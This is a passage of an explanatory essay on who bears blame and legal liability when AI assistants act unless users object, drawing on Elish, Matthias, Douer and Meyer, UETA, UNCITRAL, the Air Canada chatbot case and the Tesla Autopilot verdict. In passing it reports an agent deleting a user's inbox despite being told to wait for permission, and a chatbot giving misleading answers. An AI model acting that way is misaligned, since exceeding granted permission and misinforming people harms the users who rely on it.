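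The comparison with agents is also limited, because a backup driver is sitting in the car and has agreed to watch the road, while a silent user may be asleep. But *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people put some of the blame even on the occupant of a fully automated car, who had no control over it. The researchers suggest that people may see getting into the car as accepting some responsibility.

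### Blame for following a default and for setting one

*Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the case of defaults, with 270 participants in groups of six. Three members of each group chose in turn between giving everyone 5 points and giving themselves 9 each and the other three 1 each. One option was preselected and counted as their choice if they did nothing for 30 seconds, and the majority choice won. The other three could then give up a point of their own to take away up to seven points in total from the deciders.

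Following the default partly protected some people from punishment. Deciders whose choice made an unequal split final lost an estimated 0.95 points if they had overridden an equal default, but 0.51 if they had followed an unequal one. The person who first chose the unequal split was not protected in this way. The evidence for protection is weak because the default's effect largely disappeared once Kraus accounted for people's other reasons for punishing, and because only 54 of 270 group decisions ended in an unequal split.

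The experimenters had preselected the option, and participants couldn't punish them. The result therefore concerns people who follow a default and doesn't show how much blame goes to whoever set it.

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* describes a 2020 study in which participants read about an oil spill involving a faulty rig. They held the company that had made the decisions about the rig more responsible than the company that had installed it. By analogy, people may blame the bank that made cancellation the default more than the software that carried it out. The analogy is limited, though, because nobody in the oil-spill story had stayed passive.

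Researchers could test this directly with a story about the lost photographs. They could vary whether the user, the bank or the developer switched the mode on, and whether the user read the message. Participants would then rate separately how much each party is to blame.

### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators sometimes do the same for a technical system. They absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

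One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator, and operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident, but newspapers mainly reported human error.

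Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them on this model, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can officially fail.

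A veto window could likewise protect an agent by shifting blame to the user. If the bank's records show that it sent a message with a "keep" button and got no objection, the product worked as designed, even if hardly anyone could have responded in ten minutes. The analysts who seldom mentioned their agent when explaining its choices would have taken the blame for those choices themselves.

The operators and pilots in these cases made serious mistakes, and in 2018 the safety driver of a self-driving Uber was looking down shortly before the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. But the Uber software had also failed to recognize the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while that software was driving. Elish objects to accounts that blame only the nearest human.

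A few famous accidents aren't enough to establish how often operators get blamed, and Elish describes one case where they didn't. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and people blamed its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to find the software error before the press reported it. An agent's user is more likely to be blamed when there was a visible warning and people want an explanation the same day.

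### The responsibility gap

A crumple zone puts too much blame on one person, but there may also be cases where nobody deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, people have held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns can behave in ways neither could have predicted, so Matthias argues that holding them responsible would be wrong. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

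The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that people can feel less responsible without shifting that responsibility to anyone else. Its 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone get into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the available ones. Some participants could choose from six actions, but for most, an AI system had blocked some of these, leaving four, two or one. The last flight always ended in a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but they didn't hold the developer more responsible.

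Participants felt about as responsible with two options as with six. They rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this feeling of responsibility by adding choices that make no real difference. A permission prompt that offers "approve" or "decline" may also fail to give users a real choice if declining stops the whole job.

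*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) groups the answers to Matthias. Fatalists think nothing can close the gap. Deflationists think it isn't a real problem because existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. Constructive proposals fall between these two positions. Tigard focuses on who should put things right from now on. Goetze argues that people can be responsible for what a system does because they are closely tied to it, even if they weren't at fault. Danaher examines a narrower gap in criminal law, where people want to punish someone but there is no suitable person to punish.

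For most default actions, the gap seems small. The bank couldn't predict that its assistant would misjudge this customer's photo service, but it could measure how often the assistant misjudges and how many customers object in time. Similarly, an insurer can't predict which house will burn down but knows roughly how many will. The bank chose the default for its customers as a group, so it can answer for that choice on the basis of these overall rates.

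Matthias's argument is stronger when an agent does something nobody set it to do. Yue had told her agent to wait for permission, and no one had chosen "delete the inbox" as the default. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that such responsibility gaps arise because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over an agent. But complete control is a high standard. A dog owner doesn't have it, and is still responsible for unleashing a dog that bites. Likewise, a developer that can't predict an agent's mistakes can still be responsible for releasing it without a working stop button.

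*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with large numbers of agents, responsibility could become so diffuse that it no longer has much effect. If the bank's assistant asks a seller's agent to pause the account and the seller's agent closes it, there are two more companies to blame. The answer is probably to decide beforehand who must compensate the customer, without waiting for agreement on who was at fault.

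### A score for the user's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a human contributes to what happens. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability q, the entropy in bits is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

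It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. If Z is the outcome and Y is everything the machine contributed, the human's share of responsibility is

Resp = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known. The human scores 0 if the machine's part fully determines the outcome, and 1 if it gives no information about it.

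Suppose an assistant reviews a long list of subscriptions and proposes cancelling half of them. In every row of this table except the last, the user only responds to the assistant's proposals.

| What the user does | Share cancelled | H(Z) | H(Z given Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every proposal | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 3% of proposals at random | 48.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
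| Refuses 20% at random | 40% | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Refuses every proposal | 0% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Ignores the assistant and tosses a coin for each subscription | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

A user who approves everything scores zero, as does an absent user under cancel-unless-stopped, because in both cases the assistant's proposals alone determine what gets cancelled. Under ask-first, an absent user has the same effect as one who refuses everything. The outcome never varies, so the formula divides zero by zero.

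The score measures a user's influence, regardless of how carefully they decide. The coin-tosser gets the highest score without thinking about any of the subscriptions. Someone who studies every proposal and agrees each time, because the assistant is always right, gets zero.

Douer and Meyer apply their model to weapons that find targets automatically, comparing a system that needs a human's approval to fire with one that fires unless a human stops it. They treat the two alike because they assume the human always makes a decision, so the model leaves out passive users. They conclude that human responsibility in such systems is often low even when the human has major tasks, and that a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" can therefore be misleading.

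A low score isn't enough to decide how much blame a user deserves. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility, which they measure, from role responsibility, the duties that come with a job. Their score is also an average over many events, and a judgment about one event can be quite different. They describe another model that scores a person at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. If the user's refusal alone would have saved the photographs, N is 0 and the user scores 1. The same user can therefore score 0 for their average influence and 1 for this cancellation.

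Whether a score of zero excuses the user depends on how it came about. If the assistant sends sixty unclear prompts a day, the design leaves the user little real control, and the company is more to blame. A user who gets one clear prompt a week, with a day to answer, and approves it without reading bears more of the blame, because they had control and could have known what they were approving. If nearly all of a product's users score close to zero, the company should examine its design before blaming them for carelessness.

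Another reason not to excuse users completely is that people may choose more carefully when they have to answer for their choices. *Consumer Choice of Default Options* describes an experiment in which participants chose an investment strategy. The default didn't influence those held highly accountable for their choice, who more often picked a strategy that matched the risk they wanted to take. An employer could therefore tell staff in advance that they may have to explain what they let an agent do. That would be fair only if the agent made few enough requests for them to read each one, and it would make no difference to someone who was asleep when the request arrived.

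## Who is liable in law

Who deserves the blame and who has to pay are separate questions. Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer one morning that it will move them to a cheaper photo service, and the customer doesn't reply. That evening, the assistant cancels the old service and buys a year of the new one for $60. The old seller then erases ten years of the customer's photographs. A court would have to decide whether the purchase and the cancellation bind the customer, whether the customer can undo them, and who pays for the lost photographs.

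The customer could lose to both sellers and still win against the bank. The sellers' case depends mostly on whether they received a valid order or cancellation, while the bank has to explain why its assistant sent those messages.

### Contracts made without a human

The main American rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer.

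UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic messages, without a person reviewing it. The seller's checkout page and the bank's assistant both fit this definition. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The customer therefore can't escape the $60 purchase just because no human approved it. According to the drafters' official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

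The comments also describe an electronic agent as a tool, and under them, whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results. In one example, a company's computer orders goods when its stock information meets preset conditions. The order counts as the company's act, as if an employee had sent it.

That reasoning fits a business that chose its own reorder level better than a customer whose bank recently switched on an assistant. UETA removes the objection that no human took part, but it doesn't change the rest of contract law. The customer could still argue that the assistant was the bank's tool and that the bank had no authority to buy anything for them. The drafters also expected that programs might learn to act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

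Under section 15 of UETA, a person receives an electronic message when it reaches a system that they use for messages of that kind and can retrieve it from, whether or not they know it has arrived. The comments compare this to a letter that the recipient never reads. A customer on a long flight has therefore probably received the bank's announcement in the legal sense, but may not have if the bank sent it to an address they use only for newsletters. Receiving a proposal isn't the same as accepting it, though, and silence seldom counts as acceptance.

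### Whose action was it?

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tried to update such rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The law expressly covers systems whose output isn't fully predictable. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that explains each article.

Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected. The guide lists factors that may help identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings, and who benefits from the action.

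In the photo example, the bank deployed the assistant and controls how it works, but the customer gets the cheaper service, so it is unclear which of them is using it. A court might decide that the bank made the purchase on the customer's behalf. It would then apply the law of agency, which governs when one person can make contracts for another, to decide whether the bank had the customer's authority. The answer is easier if the customer installed the assistant and chose the act-unless-stopped setting, because the customer is then clearly the one using it.

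An optional article 8 gives some protection against surprises. The other side can't rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

- The person responsible for the action couldn't reasonably have expected it.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the person didn't expect it.

If the assistant bought 500 one-year plans for the same household, both conditions would probably hold, because any seller should suspect a malfunction. With a single plan, the second condition fails because the seller sees an ordinary order. The first may fail too, because it depends on what the customer could reasonably have expected, and the bank had announced the purchase that morning. An announced default action is therefore harder to disown than a malfunction, even for a customer who missed the announcement.

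A model law has no force until a country adopts it. The status table UNCITRAL (2026) issued on September 1 has no column for this one, so it doesn't show whether any country has adopted it. A separate model law for Commonwealth countries is meant to make adoption easier, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

Even if a country adopts the law, it won't determine who pays for the photographs. The guide separates the question of whose action it was from the question of who is liable, and leaves any claim against the company that supplied the system to other law.

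### Undoing the order

UETA lets individuals undo a mistake they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly tell the other side, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this right in its terms.

The right depends on who made the mistake, as these examples show.

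| What went wrong | What the customer can do under UETA |
|---|---|
| The customer orders ten plans instead of one on a site that offers no chance to correct the order | Undo it, if they meet the conditions above |
| The customer makes the same mistake, but the site showed a confirmation page first | Rely on the ordinary law of mistake |
| The customer's assistant orders ten plans instead of one | Rely on the ordinary law of mistake |
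| The order changes from one plan to ten on its way to the seller, and only the customer used an agreed check that would have caught this | Undo it |

Someone who lets an agent shop for them therefore loses a protection they would have had when shopping alone. Under the official comments, an agent's mistake is a system error, and the law of mistake applies unless the parties had agreed on a check that would have caught it. According to the comments, that law lets a party escape a contract if they didn't bear the risk of the mistake and the other side had reason to know about it. A seller that receives a normal-looking order for one photo plan has no reason to know that the agent made a mistake.

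The comments recommend that sellers use confirmation pages so people can catch their own errors. But an agent that has chosen the wrong product will probably confirm it, because it has no independent judgment to check its choice against.

The customer might have a better chance of using this right against the bank. If they meant to tap "keep" but tapped "switch", and the app gave them no way to correct the mistake, they made an error in dealing with what is arguably the bank's electronic agent. The right is much harder to apply to a customer who tapped nothing, because UETA lets people undo the effect of an electronic record that resulted from their error, and a passive customer sent no record.

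The customer may recover the $60 more easily through a refund policy or a card dispute than through a legal argument about mistake. The photographs would still be lost, even if the customer could legally undo the cancellation, because the restored account would be empty.

### An airline answers for its chatbot

If the photographs are gone, the customer can only hope for compensation, most obviously from the bank. The bank might argue that the assistant made the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected a similar defense.

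Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for flights the same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its reply also linked to a page stating that they couldn't apply after traveling. Moffatt paid the normal fare for two flights and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

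Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

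The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

The need to rely on the statement matters a great deal for passive users, who may not have read it. Suppose the bank's message wrongly promised that the old service would keep the photographs for 30 days. A customer who read the promise and let the deadline pass because of it has a claim much like Moffatt's. A customer who was on a flight and never read it didn't rely on it. Despite the same loss, they would need a different argument, such as that the bank was careless to use this setting for people who might not see the message.

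The bank might argue that both customers could have checked the old seller's terms. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another. That reasoning helps the customers somewhat, but the bank's argument is stronger than Air Canada's was because the correct information here was on another company's site.

The decision also doesn't settle whether the bank could avoid liability through contract terms that make customers responsible for everything its assistant does. Air Canada claimed that its terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether they did. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, though the reasoning is simple enough that many probably would.

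### A driver who looked away

Moffatt had done nothing wrong. When a user has also been careless, a court may have to divide the fault, as a Florida jury did after a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

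Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault because he was distracted, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports. In August 2025, the jury put most of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million out of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to $243 million.

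Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked the court in July to throw out the verdict. It objects to a product liability rule that would require carmakers to add features that aren't industry standard.

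Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit would be about $129 million, and Tesla would owe about $172 million in total. The appeals court could therefore reduce the amount by $71 million even if it agreed with the jury about everything else.

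The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla doesn't deserve punishment, because it did nothing reprehensible and the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The jury's finding is a weak reason, since the driver's share of the blame has already reduced the compensation Tesla owes and doesn't show that Tesla behaved well. The real dispute is over whether Tesla did anything reprehensible. Electrek argues that the driver trusted Autopilot to prevent such a crash because of how Tesla had marketed it.

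Carmakers worry that juries will blame them even when drivers act recklessly, Fortune (2025) reports. Companies that sell agents have a similar reason to worry, because the jury held Tesla partly liable even though the driver could have stopped the car.

However, McGee was the driver of a moving car and had a clear duty to watch the road. A customer asleep during a veto window has taken on no comparable duty, especially if the bank chose the setting. The people who sued Tesla were also bystanders rather than users, so their closest match in the photo example is the sister who shares the account. Suppose she values her lost photographs at $3,000, and a court puts 33% of the fault on the bank and the rest on the customer who ignored the message. The bank would owe her $990, and the customer would be responsible for the other $2,010. If the photographs belonged to the customer, a court that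 divides fault this way would usually reduce the customer's award by their share of the fault.

Neither the Air Canada decision nor the Tesla verdict concerned someone who was told about an action in advance and didn't respond. A court hearing such a case will have to decide how much fault, if any, that person bears for not replying.

### Proving what happened

A customer with a good claim may still struggle to prove it. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but in the Florida case, Tesla told the people suing it that certain crash data didn't exist. An outside researcher later recovered the data, and the judge penalized the company for "willful" violations, Electrek reports.

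A passive user who never opened the assistant's message is unlikely to have saved it, while the bank has records of what the assistant announced, when it acted and why. UNCITRAL's guide mentions operation logs and malfunction reports as information that a law might require companies to disclose, but the model law leaves that decision to other legislation. The guide acknowledges that the parties may be unable to get information about how the system works, particularly when another company runs the system and can protect that information from disclosure.

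A log can show when the assistant sent the message but not whether the customer read it. Under UETA, even an automatic acknowledgment shows only that a message arrived. If the bank had recorded the outcome as "approved", the customer could ask the bank to show what they had done to approve it.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

All of these disputes begin after the harm, but legislators can also set duties in advance. The EU's AI Act, for example, has articles on human oversight and on the companies that deploy AI systems. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026, so when an assistant went on sale could affect which rules on defective products apply to it.

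In May 2025, the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit organization, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. They are the most specific proposal for assistants that buy and cancel things. They aren't law, but they could become a basis for it. According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 6 requires suppliers to use either a confirmation model or an objection model, or else let consumers opt out entirely. The confirmation model means asking first and the objection model means acting unless stopped, so the rules wouldn't ban the bank's setting. Other articles deal with suppliers' conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users when they learn of a problematic trader.

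Under article 22, an assistant's action doesn't always bind the consumer if it departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this is fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Tang also thought some liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the obligations may be too rigid.

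Tang's point about traders is a good one. The new photo service received a normal order and couldn't know that the customer was asleep. If the order doesn't bind the customer, the seller loses a sale because of another company's mistake. It would often be fairer to let the order stand and have the bank refund the $60, since the bank chose the setting and can measure how often it goes wrong. Having to pay for unwanted purchases and cancellations would also give the bank a reason to ask first when mistakes are expensive. This wouldn't work as well for an agent from a small supplier that can't afford to pay. Participants in the institute's discussion raised insurance as well as how to divide the risk.
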